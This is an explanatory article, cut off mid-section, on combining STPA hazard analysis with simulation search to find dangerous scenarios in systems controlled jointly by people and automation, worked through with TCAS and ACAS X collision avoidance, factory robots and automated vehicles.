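# Using simulation to find hazardous scenarios in systems controlled jointly by humans and AI

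## Human-AI control loops and the language of hazard analysis

In a human-AI control loop, a person and an AI system both influence one process, each acting on feedback about it. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system turn the same front wheels, and a pilot and a collision avoidance computer both affect whether an airliner climbs or descends. These loops are hard to check for safety because the same action can be right at one moment and dangerous a few seconds later, depending on the surroundings and on what the other controller is doing.

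One way to look for the dangerous combinations is to pair structured hazard analysis with simulation. Analysts first identify the states the system must never enter and the commands that could lead to them. They then simulate the system, with a program standing in for the person, and search for runs that end in one of those states. Several of the classic studies examined conventional automation, whose rules engineers wrote by hand or computed in advance, rather than AI that learns from data. Airborne collision avoidance is conventional automation too, but it makes a good first case because the division of labour is simple. The computer issues an instruction, and the pilot carries it out after a delay.

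### The control loop

The vocabulary comes from control engineering. In Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for practising engineers, a controller sends control actions, or commands, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the result. The controller has a control algorithm, which selects the next command, and a process model, which is its internal representation of the process, such as whether an aircraft is descending or a car is in reverse. A person's process model is usually called a mental model, and their control algorithm consists of procedures and decision-making habits.

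A controller chooses commands based on its process model, so an error in that model can produce a wrong command even when the algorithm is sound. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake controller on a landing aircraft. The wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero during anti-skid operation. The process model then shows that the aircraft has stopped, so the controller does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

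When a person and an AI system control a process together, each has its own model of that process, built from different feedback. Each also needs some model of the other. A pilot has to know what the computer is about to recommend or do, and the computer's designers have to assume something about how fast the pilot will react. Engineers can inspect the computer's models and rerun them on the same inputs, but the pilot's depend on training and past experience and aren't written down. A person may also have good reasons to ignore commands from another controller. An arrow between controllers in an engineer's diagram shows only that the design provides a channel for commands, not that they will be obeyed.

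### Advice, supervision and shared control

The person's importance depends on where the AI system sits in the control loop. An advisory system sends its output to a person, who decides whether to act. A supervised system sends commands directly to the process while a person watches and can step in. For example, the crew arms the automatic brake before landing, monitors it, and can switch it off and brake manually. Under shared control, the person and the machine each send commands directly to the same process. This allows a fast response, but Leveson and Thomas warn that it can also diffuse responsibility and lead each controller to make mistaken assumptions about what the other is doing.

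A recent advisory system is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced over Washington in September 2026. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, the tool analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict conflicts, and updates its planning recommendations through the day. Air traffic controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated". *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to a national command center, which passes them to the facilities in charge of the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

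Several people therefore stand between the software and any aircraft. This makes a bad recommendation less likely to take effect directly, but the recommendations still shape traffic, and their safety depends on how well those people can judge them. In an October 9 letter from Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), members of Congress complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that some frontline staff had learned of the tool only days ahead or not at all. The FAA announced on November 10 that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers. Pope notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions.

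### TCAS, ACAS X and the near mid-air collision

Airborne collision avoidance is also advisory, but it leaves the person far less time to respond. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) recounts how mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led US authorities to require large aircraft to carry a system that works independently of air traffic control. This system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and operates mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. It first issues a traffic alert to tell the pilot that another aircraft is near. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate.

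TCAS chooses the advisory by hand-written rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft at constant velocity and checks how soon and how closely they will pass. If an advisory is needed, it projects the outcome of a standard climb and of a standard descent, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then selects the weakest available advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation, which is 400 feet in Katz and colleagues' example. Every projection uses a simple model of the human, in which the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then applies a constant vertical acceleration.

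Responding later than those five seconds can sharply reduce the separation between aircraft. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and TCAS instructs one crew to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, a maneuver calculated to give exactly 400 feet of separation if the crew responds in five seconds. That rate is 25 feet per second, so each further second of delay reduces the separation at the closest point by about 25 feet. A crew that takes 18 seconds descends 325 feet less, which leaves 75 feet of separation, assuming TCAS issues no stronger advisory in the meantime.

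ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that engineers compute in advance. For vertical advisories, each entry covers a state *s* made up of five quantities: the altitude difference, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The table gives a value *Q* to every possible advisory *a* in that state. In its standard form the calculation is:

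Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here *R* is the immediate reward or penalty, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum runs over the advisories *a′* available there. The computation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards in time, a method called dynamic programming. Collision states carry a large penalty and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory a small one, so the table balances safety against needless alerts. In flight, sensors cannot measure the exact state with certainty, so ACAS X weights the values by the probability of each state and picks the advisory with the highest average.

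TCAS assumes that the pilot responds after a fixed delay, whereas ACAS X models the delay with a geometric distribution, in which the pilot has the same chance of starting to respond at each time step. The optimisation therefore accounts for slow responses. It also produces behaviour that a pilot might not expect. When an intruder is at nearly the same altitude and both aircraft are level, the best choice can be to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher. ACAS X is not learned AI in the usual sense, since engineers compute the table from an explicit model.

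Engineers measure how well either system works by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A computer can test for this without knowing the shape of either aircraft. According to modelling that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and their crews respond to its advisories.

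### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and their causes, including causes that involve no breakdown. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by identifying the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, here death, injury or the destruction of an aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the collision avoidance example, the hazard, labelled H-1, can be a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Most near mid-air collisions do no harm, and Katz and colleagues give an estimated probability below 0.1 that one becomes a collision. Which ones do is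 a matter of chance, so designers can control only how often near mid-air collisions occur.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback returns. The flight crew commands the aircraft and receives advisories from the collision avoidance system and radio instructions from an air traffic controller. Under current procedures, an advisory takes priority over the controller's instructions, and a controller who learns that a crew is responding to one must stop giving that aircraft separation guidance. Until the controller learns of it, the crew may receive conflicting vertical instructions from the system and the controller. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed the controller's instructions instead of its conflicting TCAS advisory.

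In the third step, analysts check every command in the diagram for unsafe control actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the method to AI, stresses that a command is unsafe only in a particular context. The context is the values of the conditions that determine whether the command is safe. STPA considers four ways a command can be unsafe, and the crew's command to descend illustrates each.

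| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The crew stays level when another aircraft is closing at the same altitude |
| Given | The crew descends when the other aircraft is just below |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The crew starts down too late to pass clear |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The crew levels off before the other aircraft has passed |

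Leveson and Thomas hold that the four categories are complete. The contexts to pair with them are far too many to list. A full entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard:

> UCA-1: The flight crew starts to descend too late (more than N seconds after the advisory) when another aircraft is closing at the same altitude and neither has yet changed its vertical rate. [H-1]

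The analysts set N for the aircraft and airspace in question. The context has to describe the true state of affairs. What the crew believed belongs to the fourth step, where analysts write loss scenarios, the chains of causes that explain why an unsafe control action happens or why a safe one is not carried out. One for UCA-1 might read:

> Two aircraft in level flight approach each other in busy airspace near an airport. The collision avoidance system issues one crew an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which is enough if the crew responds within five seconds. The crew has had several needless advisories here before. An air traffic controller has just pointed out a nearby aircraft, which the crew can see. The crew mistakes it for the one that triggered the advisory, judges that it will pass clear, and looks again before acting. The crew starts to descend after 18 seconds [UCA-1],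 and the two aircraft on conflicting paths pass 75 feet apart vertically [H-1].

In a second kind of loss scenario, the controller gives the correct command but the system does not carry it out properly, as when the crew pushes the nose down in time but the aircraft responds sluggishly.

### Accidents without a broken part

In this scenario the transponders, the software and the radio all work as designed. Procedure told the crew to follow the advisory, but treating the crew as the failed component would leave the cause in place, because a different crew would face the same pressures. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), which draws on interviews with pilots, traces the weakness of TCAS to a mismatch between the deterministic pilot its designers assumed and the way real pilots behave. Frequent needless advisories, combined with pilots' own goals, produce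 responses that are bad for the system as a whole.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident with the same structure. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore blocked the thrust reversers, as it was designed to do to stop pilots from deploying them in the air. The crew expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

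Older methods start from a system's components. Failure modes and effects analysis considers how each component could fail and follows the consequences. Fault tree analysis links failures into chains that end in an accident and combines their probabilities. Both work well when components fail independently and at random, which is roughly true of valves and relays. Software and people do not fit that assumption. A program with a flawed specification, for example, does the same wrong thing every time the same conditions recur. STPA starts from the hazard and works down to its causes, only one of which is component failure. It is a worst-case method that identifies what to prevent without estimating how often it will happen.

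According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found everything the traditional methods found, and more, in every comparison. They are proponents of the method and their handbook omits the references, so the claim needs independent support. Engineers have nonetheless applied STPA to learned systems. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies it to a neural network controller with a safety mechanism that operates while the controller runs. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that an AI system can behave exactly as it was trained to and still contribute to a hazard. But they analyze only a simple control loop and leave controllers that are part human and part AI to later work.

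### From analysis to simulation

A simulation is a computer model that steps a process and its controllers forward in time. An STPA diagram can't be run this way, and Leveson and Thomas point out that it often contains elements, especially people, for which no executable model exists. The simulation's builders therefore have to supply what the diagram leaves open. The AI or automated component whose behaviour they want to examine is called the system under test, and one complete simulated run is called a scenario. In the collision avoidance case, a scenario combines the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, the pilot's delay and response, and disturbances such as an unexpected turn by the other aircraft.

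Falsification means searching for a scenario that breaks a safety requirement, such as the requirement that no near mid-air collision occurs. One such scenario is enough to show that the simulated system does not meet the requirement. A search that finds none proves much less, because it has tried only some of the possible scenarios. Katz and colleagues make this point about stress tests of collision avoidance systems, including ACAS X, and contrast them with formal methods, which can give guarantees by covering every outcome allowed by a stated set of assumptions. A failure found in simulation also depends on assumptions. If the simulated pilot waits 18 seconds in a situation where real crews respond in five, the pilot model is wrong, and the failure may not be evidence of a problem with the aircraft.

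## Why the hazards cannot all be listed in advance

Analysts cannot list every context in which a command is dangerous, because even a short list of conditions produces more combinations than anyone can examine, and the list may leave out a condition that matters. Faster computers help with the number of combinations but not with a missing condition. If analysts had a complete list, they could check a design against it and would not need to search for hazards in simulation.

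### One command in different contexts

Whether an instruction to descend is safe can depend on a single condition. Suppose another aircraft is closing at the same altitude, and TCAS tells the crew to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. At 10,000 feet above the ground, this is a sound way to avoid a collision. At 1,100 feet, an aircraft that kept descending would hit the ground in 44 seconds, and at 100 feet, in four. The three cases differ only in height above the ground, since the two aircraft have the same positions and speeds relative to each other in each.

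The designers of TCAS allowed for this. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude*, the system issues no advisories to descend below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and no resolution advisories at all below about 1,000 feet. It measures this height with a radio altimeter. But the same notice reports a resolution advisory at about 100 feet, apparently because the altimeter data were wrong. Analysts therefore have to consider both the true height and the height in the software's process model.

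Learned controllers depend on context in the same way. ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft, advises turns, and engineers have trained neural networks to replace its large table. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a simulated encounter in which the aircraft had already cleared the path of a much faster intruder. The network first gave no alert, then advised a right turn. The turn eventually took the aircraft back into the intruder's path and caused a near mid-air collision that would not otherwise have happened.

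### Counting the combinations

Suppose that *k* conditions determine whether a command is safe, and that each can take *m* values. Every value of one condition can occur with every value of the others, so there are m^k contexts. Analysts have to check each control action in each context, for each of the four ways a command can be unsafe. They also have to consider when the relevant events happen and in what order. With *a* control actions and *T* possible timings, the total is:

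N = m^k × a × 4 × T

This example uses eight conditions for the collision avoidance loop. Five are the quantities that define a state in the ACAS X table for vertical advisories. The other three are the height above the ground, the air traffic controller's latest instruction, and the equipment on the other aircraft. Equipment matters because some aircraft do not report their altitude. According to an FAA booklet on TCAS, hosted by SKYbrary, TCAS can issue a traffic alert about such an aircraft, but it needs the other aircraft's altitude to select a resolution advisory.

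If each of the eight conditions takes five values, there are 5^8 = 390,625 contexts. The crew has three control actions (climb, descend or stay level), so there are 390,625 × 3 × 4 = 4,687,500 entries to check. If the advisory, the controller's instruction and the crew's response can each happen in any second of a 30-second encounter, there are also 30^3 = 27,000 timings, which include every possible order of the three events. Multiplying the entries by the timings gives about 127 billion cases.

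Many of these cases are impossible or harmless. Some are also double-counted, because "too early or too late" is already one of the four ways a command can be unsafe, but dropping the factor of four would still leave about 32 billion. A computer that simulated 1,000 encounters per second would need four years for the full set, and a thousand such computers could finish in under two days. But five values are very few for a quantity such as altitude difference. With ten values per condition, the total grows 256-fold, and the thousand computers would need about a year. Each additional condition with ten values, such as the crew's workload, would multiply that time by ten.

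The tables that engineers compute for real systems are also large. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven quantities that define an encounter for ACAS Xu: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, the distance between them, two angles, two speeds and the previous advisory. The system has five possible outputs, since it can give no alert or advise a weak or strong turn to either side. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) puts the grid at 120 million points, which makes 600 million pairs of state and advisory. Computers can fill a table of that size, so size alone does not rule out a complete list. But the grid describes only two aircraft, and it omits what a pilot has noticed, believes or intends to do.

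Even a simple job allows many possible sequences of human actions. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a factory worker who shares a space with a robot arm and a driverless cart. In the expected routine, the worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for the cart to pass, walks back to the robot, puts the part down and waits again. These six steps use four actions: walk, pick up, wait and put down. If the worker could take any of the four at each step, there would be 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences.

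The worker can also carry out each sequence in different ways. Huck and colleagues vary the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the worker puts the part. Five values for each of these three parameters give 5^3 = 125 variations per sequence, or 512,000 behaviours in all. This count includes only variation in the worker's behaviour, because every run starts from the same state and the machines always respond in the same way to the same behaviour. At ten seconds per run, simulating all 512,000 behaviours would take 59 days, and a change to the layout would require repeating all the runs.

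Some of the sequences are impossible, such as a worker putting down a part before picking one up. Discarding these shortens the list, but Huck and colleagues still consider it infeasible to simulate every possible behaviour, so they direct their search towards riskier behaviours. They also warn that simulating only the expected routine can miss critical hazards.

Analysts who use STPA avoid much of this counting by grouping contexts. A phrase such as "when another aircraft is closing at the same altitude" covers a huge number of grid points. The lists still get long. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of an automated vehicle, derived 103 distinct loss scenarios from one example hazard. Its descriptions were fairly abstract, and it notes that more detail would make the analysis less efficient for analysts.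 It does not resolve how to check that such an analysis is thorough or how well the method scales.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

All these counts depend on someone having already written down the right conditions. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 addresses the possibility that no one has. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car's electronics is faulty, for example because a camera cannot see far enough. The causes it covers include gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the designers never listed and the system therefore cannot handle (ISO, 2022).

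The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), used the words "safe" and "unsafe" and set goals for Areas 1 to 3, the ones that matter to the developers. The goals were to enlarge Area 1 or at least maintain it, to shrink Area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use, and to shrink Area 3 as far as possible with an acceptable level of effort. Each hazardous scenario that developers discover in Area 3 moves to Area 2.

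The areas are an aid to thinking, and nobody can measure Area 3 directly, because that would require a list of scenarios nobody knows. Developers have to argue indirectly that it is small, using good design practice, systematic analysis and experiments. In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues regard the scenarios in Area 3 as the most critical. They propose reducing the number of these scenarios by varying the parameters of known hazardous scenarios in simulation.

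Varying the conditions in a simulation can uncover a dangerous combination of them, but it cannot add a condition that the simulation lacks. ISO gives the example of an automated parking system in a car with a large item sticking out of its open trunk. If every simulated car has a closed trunk, varying the speed, the distance and the size of the parking space will never reveal the problem. Once someone thinks of the open trunk, the designers can easily fix the problem by allowing automatic parking only when the trunk is closed.

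### People who adapt and components that learn

People's behaviour is hard to list partly because it changes in response to the system. ISO notes that drivers may misuse a system because they are overconfident in its performance. Its examples include a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free highway assistant is steering, and one who thinks a function is on when it is off. A driver who has seen the assistant steer correctly for months has less reason to keep watching it. If an analysis before release assumes a fixed range for the driver's attention, that range may be wrong a year later even if the software has not changed.

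In ISO's account of a highway assistant with a driver-monitoring camera, such a change leads to harm only in combination with other conditions. Some condition on the road must lead the assistant to choose a wrong path, the driver must be too inattentive to correct it in time, and some other condition must prevent the camera from detecting the inattention. Testing the steering and the camera separately might reveal both weaknesses, but it would not show how often they coincide with an inattentive driver.

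Learned components add a different difficulty. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians by supplying examples, and training produces a rule that nobody has stated. Analysts cannot go through such a rule line by line to find the cases it leaves out. ISO considers failures to perceive the surroundings, and behaviour that differs from what people expect, particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. The 2019 forerunner gives the example of a detector that classifies a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast to be one. To list this case in advance, someone would have had to think of both the skateboard and the speed check.

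*STPD* (Harel, 2026) argues that STPA itself has this weakness, because it assumes that analysts can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. Harel argues that this assumption no longer holds when operating conditions keep changing, AI components change their behaviour, and the people and machines involved interpret the situation differently. One of Harel's examples, which involves conventional automation, is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone had changed the battery in a GPS unit, which then reset and replaced the target's coordinates with its own.

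Harel proposes that designers define a limited number of operating scenarios and that the running system check which one applies. If none clearly does, the system switches to a safe mode that permits only conservative actions. Harel is promoting his own method, and the paper argues for it mainly from past accidents, not trials. His point about design-time analysis does not depend on this proposal, because nobody can list in advance behaviour that people will develop only after they have used the system.

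### Thomas's method for building scenarios

The opposing view is that analysts need not list concrete cases at all if they can cover every kind of case. The weak point of STPA has been its last step, the writing of loss scenarios. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) quotes an earlier description of this step as "the usual 'magic' one". Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, replaces the magic with a fixed procedure. John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, starts from each unsafe control action and derives four abstract classes of scenario, according to where in the control loop things go wrong. For UCA-1, in which the crew starts to descend too late, they are:

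| Where the problem lies | Scenario for UCA-1 |
|---|---|
| Controller | The crew receives the advisory in time but starts down too late |
| Feedback | Another aircraft is closing, but the crew does not learn of it in time |
| Control path | The crew commands the descent in time, but the command reaches the aircraft's controls too late |
| Controlled process | The controls receive the command in time, but the aircraft descends too late |

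Analysts first look for a design change that would deal with a whole class of scenarios. Where they need more detail, they ask engineers and operators what could cause the scenario, both with and without a failed component. For the controller class, Thomas's checklist includes the controller's responsibilities, beliefs about the process, way of interpreting feedback, operating mode and any conflicting inputs. Because the procedure works from the top down, analysts do not have to list every combination at the start.

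Thomas illustrates the benefit with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft under conventional automatic control. During the descent, sensors in the footpads registered the vibration of the legs unfolding. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Every part worked as specified. Thomas's scheme puts this in the feedback class, because the signal did not show that the lander was airborne. The analyst then asks what could make the sensors vibrate in the air, and an engineer who knows the lander can identify the unfolding legs, a condition that nobody had listed.

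Thomas reports that in every application so far, including aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, the procedure has revealed critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. He also reports that it takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. Thomas developed the procedure, and his slides give no count of the scenarios it missed. The results also show that analysts repeatedly thought earlier lists were good enough when they were not, which is a reason to be cautious about the new lists too. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) supports a more modest claim. It says that Thomas's approach gives more systematic coverage and that STPA identified causes that an existing safety argument for an AI system had not made explicit, but it allows that other systematic methods might also find them.

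### What completeness means

The four classes are logically complete. When a crew descends too late, the feedback either showed the danger in time or did not. When the crew gives the right command, the command either reaches the aircraft properly or does not, and if it does, the aircraft either responds properly or does not. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, notes that a small number of abstract scenarios is easy to review for coverage, and a reviewer can see at once whether a class is missing.

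Yang, Di and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automated driving in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*. If analysts begin with a list of traffic scenarios, any relevant scenario missing from the list belongs to Area 3. The paper instead treats scenarios as results of the interaction between the car's controllers and their surroundings. They argue that completeness is then "no longer theoretically impossible", because the analysis covers the controllers and their connections. But they leave the analysis of the four areas to a later paper, so they have not shown that they can achieve completeness.

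Both arguments show completeness only for a given diagram of the control loop and a given list of unsafe control actions. If the diagram leaves out a person who can affect the process, analysts may never consider that person's commands. An analysis can also include a class but miss the important case within it. The GPS unit near Kandahar fits the feedback class, since its coordinates did not match the target, but an analyst would still have had to think of the battery.

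Nor do the classes determine which timings are dangerous. The right limit on the delay in UCA-1 depends on what the other aircraft does. Take the earlier encounter, in which a descent at 25 feet per second gives 400 feet of separation if the crew responds in five seconds. The crew then descends for 16 seconds, so the aircraft are closest 21 seconds after the advisory. If the crew responds after *t* seconds and the other aircraft has meanwhile descended *d* feet, the vertical separation at that moment is:

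separation = |25 × (21 − t) − d|

Less than 100 feet makes this a near mid-air collision if the aircraft are also close enough horizontally. Assume that they are, that both descend at constant rates, that the other aircraft starts down at the moment of the advisory, and that TCAS issues no further advisory. The dangerous response times are then:

| Descent of the other aircraft | Response times that lead to a near mid-air collision |
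|---|---|
| None | More than 17 seconds |
| 500 feet per minute | Between 10 and 18 seconds |
| 1,000 feet per minute | Between 3 and 11 seconds |

A longer delay is always worse if the other aircraft stays level, but if it descends, the dangerous delays fall within a limited range. For example, when the other aircraft descends at 1,000 feet per minute, a crew that responds after the expected five seconds passes within 50 feet of it, while a crew that waits 15 seconds passes 200 feet above it. An analyst could classify every late response correctly and still have no reason to suspect such a range. To find it, the analyst has to work out the result for each response time and each movement of the other aircraft. Exhaustive checking can do this when the model is simple enough, but with more conditions the number of cases again becomes too large, and analysts have to choose which ones to simulate.

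## Turning a hazard analysis into a simulation that can be searched

A hazard analysis is written in sentences, so analysts have to translate it into numbers and programmed rules before they can search for hazardous scenarios in a simulator. The hazard becomes a test that a computer can apply to a simulation run. The context of an unsafe control action becomes a set of parameters, each with a range, and the loss scenario becomes a disturbance that the simulator injects. These choices limit the search, which tries only values within the ranges and reports only what the test detects.

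UCA-1, in which the flight crew starts to descend too late, can serve as the example throughout.

### Failure condition and miss distance

Hazard H-1 needs little change to become a failure condition. At each time step, the simulator computes the horizontal separation *h* and the vertical separation *v* in feet, and records a failure if *h* is below 500 and *v* is below 100.

This test gives only a yes or a no, so a search that has not yet found a failure cannot tell whether it is getting closer to one. Analysts therefore add a miss distance. One that suits H-1 is:

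d = max(h / 500, v / 100)

The miss distance of a run is the lowest value that *d* reaches, and a miss distance below 1 means a near mid-air collision. In the earlier encounter where the other aircraft descends at 1,000 feet per minute, the miss distance is about 2 if the crew responds after 15 seconds and about 1.5 if it responds after 13. Neither run is a failure, but a search that keeps moving to shorter response times as the miss distance falls reaches a near mid-air collision at 10 seconds, where the miss distance is about 0.75.

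A miss distance measures how a run ended, and a bad decision can end well by luck. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, reports a case from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The pilot of a climbing Airbus A319 received an advisory to "adjust vertical speed", which always calls for a lower vertical rate, but climbed much faster instead. The A319 passed a Fokker 100 at the same altitude, 2.4 kilometres away. That gives a *d* of about 16, so a search using this formula would rank the run as very safe. Analysts who want to find wrong responses need a separate test for them.

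The score depends on the system. For the factory worker who shares a space with a robot arm, Huck and colleagues set the score to zero while the robot moves slower than a threshold, typically 250 millimetres per second. Above that speed, the score is e^(−distance) until the robot touches the worker, so it rises towards 1 as they get closer. On contact, it becomes 1 plus the ratio of the collision force to the permitted force, so a contact at half the permitted force scores 1.5. The score of a run is its highest value during the run.

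### Parameters and disturbances

The context of UCA-1 gives parameters such as the starting altitude difference and the time until the aircraft cross. The command gives others, including the crew's delay and how hard they push the nose down.

The ranges for the crew's response need care, because a range close to the standard response would test only crews that respond as the designers expected. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) sets out the response that the international rules anticipate. After a five-second delay, the pilot applies a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. For later advisories the delay falls to 2.5 seconds, and reversing or strengthening the maneuver calls for 0.35 g.

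One method used in Eurocontrol's study of 1,176 real advisories has a separate class for weak responses, in which the pilot changes the vertical rate in the right direction but not by enough. A weak response can reduce separation as much as a late one. At 0.25 g, an aircraft in level flight takes about three seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. At 0.1 g it takes nearly eight, which reduces separation by about 58 feet, the same as responding 2.3 seconds later.

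Disturbances come from the loss scenarios. Analysts can look for them using a generic list, such as the one in Thomas (2025), *Developing STPA Scenarios*, which includes late or missing feedback, inaccurate measurements and conflicting commands from another controller. Some disturbances belong in the simulation's starting state. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, points out that TCAS is designed on the assumption that it will be powered up on the ground. If a pilot restarts it in flight and its altitude defaults to zero, it will issue no resolution advisories until it gets an altimeter reading, though the pilot may think it is fully working.

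Simulations of learned systems need additional disturbances. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Small changes in the input might make its recommendation change every few moments, or the controller might take too long to understand the recommendation. A controller who repeatedly faces these problems may begin to ignore the assistant, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues did not simulate these problems, but an analyst could inject the first by changing the recommendation while the controller is deciding.

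Safety rules also add unsafe control actions to the list. Leveson notes that requiring pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it makes failing to follow TCAS a new unsafe control action. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) urged states to stress the rule after a near mid-air collision over Japan in 2001. A simulation of the loop should therefore include crews who break the rule.

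The table carries UCA-1 through the whole translation. The ranges are examples, and analysts would set their own for a particular aircraft and airspace.

| In the hazard analysis | In the simulation |
|---|---|
| H-1: near mid-air collision | Failure if *h* < 500 feet and *v* < 100 feet at the same moment; miss distance is the lowest max(h / 500, v / 100) |
| Context: another aircraft is closing at the same altitude | Altitude difference of 0 to 100 feet; 15 to 35 seconds until the aircraft cross |
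| Context: neither has yet changed its vertical rate | Both start level; the other aircraft may then climb or descend at up to 1,500 feet per minute |
| Command: the crew starts to descend too late | Delay of 0 to 25 seconds; acceleration of 0.05 to 0.35 g |
| Loss scenario: the crew mistakes a visible aircraft for the one that triggered the advisory | A third aircraft on a harmless path; a radio call that points it out; a simulated crew that holds the mistaken belief for 0 to 20 seconds |
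| Limit of N seconds | Not an input; read from the results for each encounter |

Analysts can simulate the mistake in the fifth row in two ways. The easier way is to lengthen the crew's delay without modelling the belief that causes it. This shows how much delay is dangerous, but not why the crew responds late. The harder way is to add the third aircraft to the simulation and give the simulated crew a rule for deciding which aircraft the advisory concerns. The delay then results from the situation, and a designer can test whether a clearer display shortens it. The mistake is realistic, since IATA and EUROCONTROL warn crews not to assume that an aircraft they can see is the one causing the conflict.

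### The formal search problem

Once the translation is complete, the task has a compact mathematical form. Huck and colleagues write it as four items, ⟨M, s₀, B, U⟩. *M* is the simulator, *s₀* the starting state, *B* the set of possible human behaviours and *U* the set of unsafe states. The aim is to find a behaviour *b* in *B* for which the run ends in an unsafe state:

M(s₀, b) ∈ U

In the factory example, *b* combines the worker's sequence of actions with numbers, such as walking speed, that describe how the worker carries them out. For collision avoidance, *M* contains the advisory logic, which is the system under test, and the motion of both aircraft. A behaviour *b* might consist of a delay, an acceleration and a choice between climbing and descending. *U* contains every state that meets the failure condition.

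The formula assumes that the starting state is fixed and that the machines always react the same way to the same behaviour. The human is then the only source of variation, so anyone can replay a failure by running the same *b*. Huck and colleagues consider this reasonable for industrial robots, which mostly follow fixed programs. Where a robot's stopping distance varies with its load, they propose assuming the worst case.

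Both assumptions must be relaxed for other loops. The context of UCA-1 covers many starting states, so the search has to choose *s₀* and the other aircraft's movements as well as *b*. Some AI systems also produce different outputs for the same input, as Larwood and colleagues note about generative models, so one run is not enough to determine whether *b* is dangerous. Analysts can record the random numbers used, which makes a failure repeatable, or run each *b* many times and estimate how often it leads to failure.

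### Hazard-based testing at Warwick

Researchers at the University of Warwick turned this translation into a routine for automated vehicles. *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) applies the routine to a low-speed, self-driving shuttle on limited routes. In one unsafe control action, the shuttle's path planner does not brake when the shuttle is moving and an obstacle is in front of it. These conditions give two parameters, the shuttle's speed and the obstacle's position.

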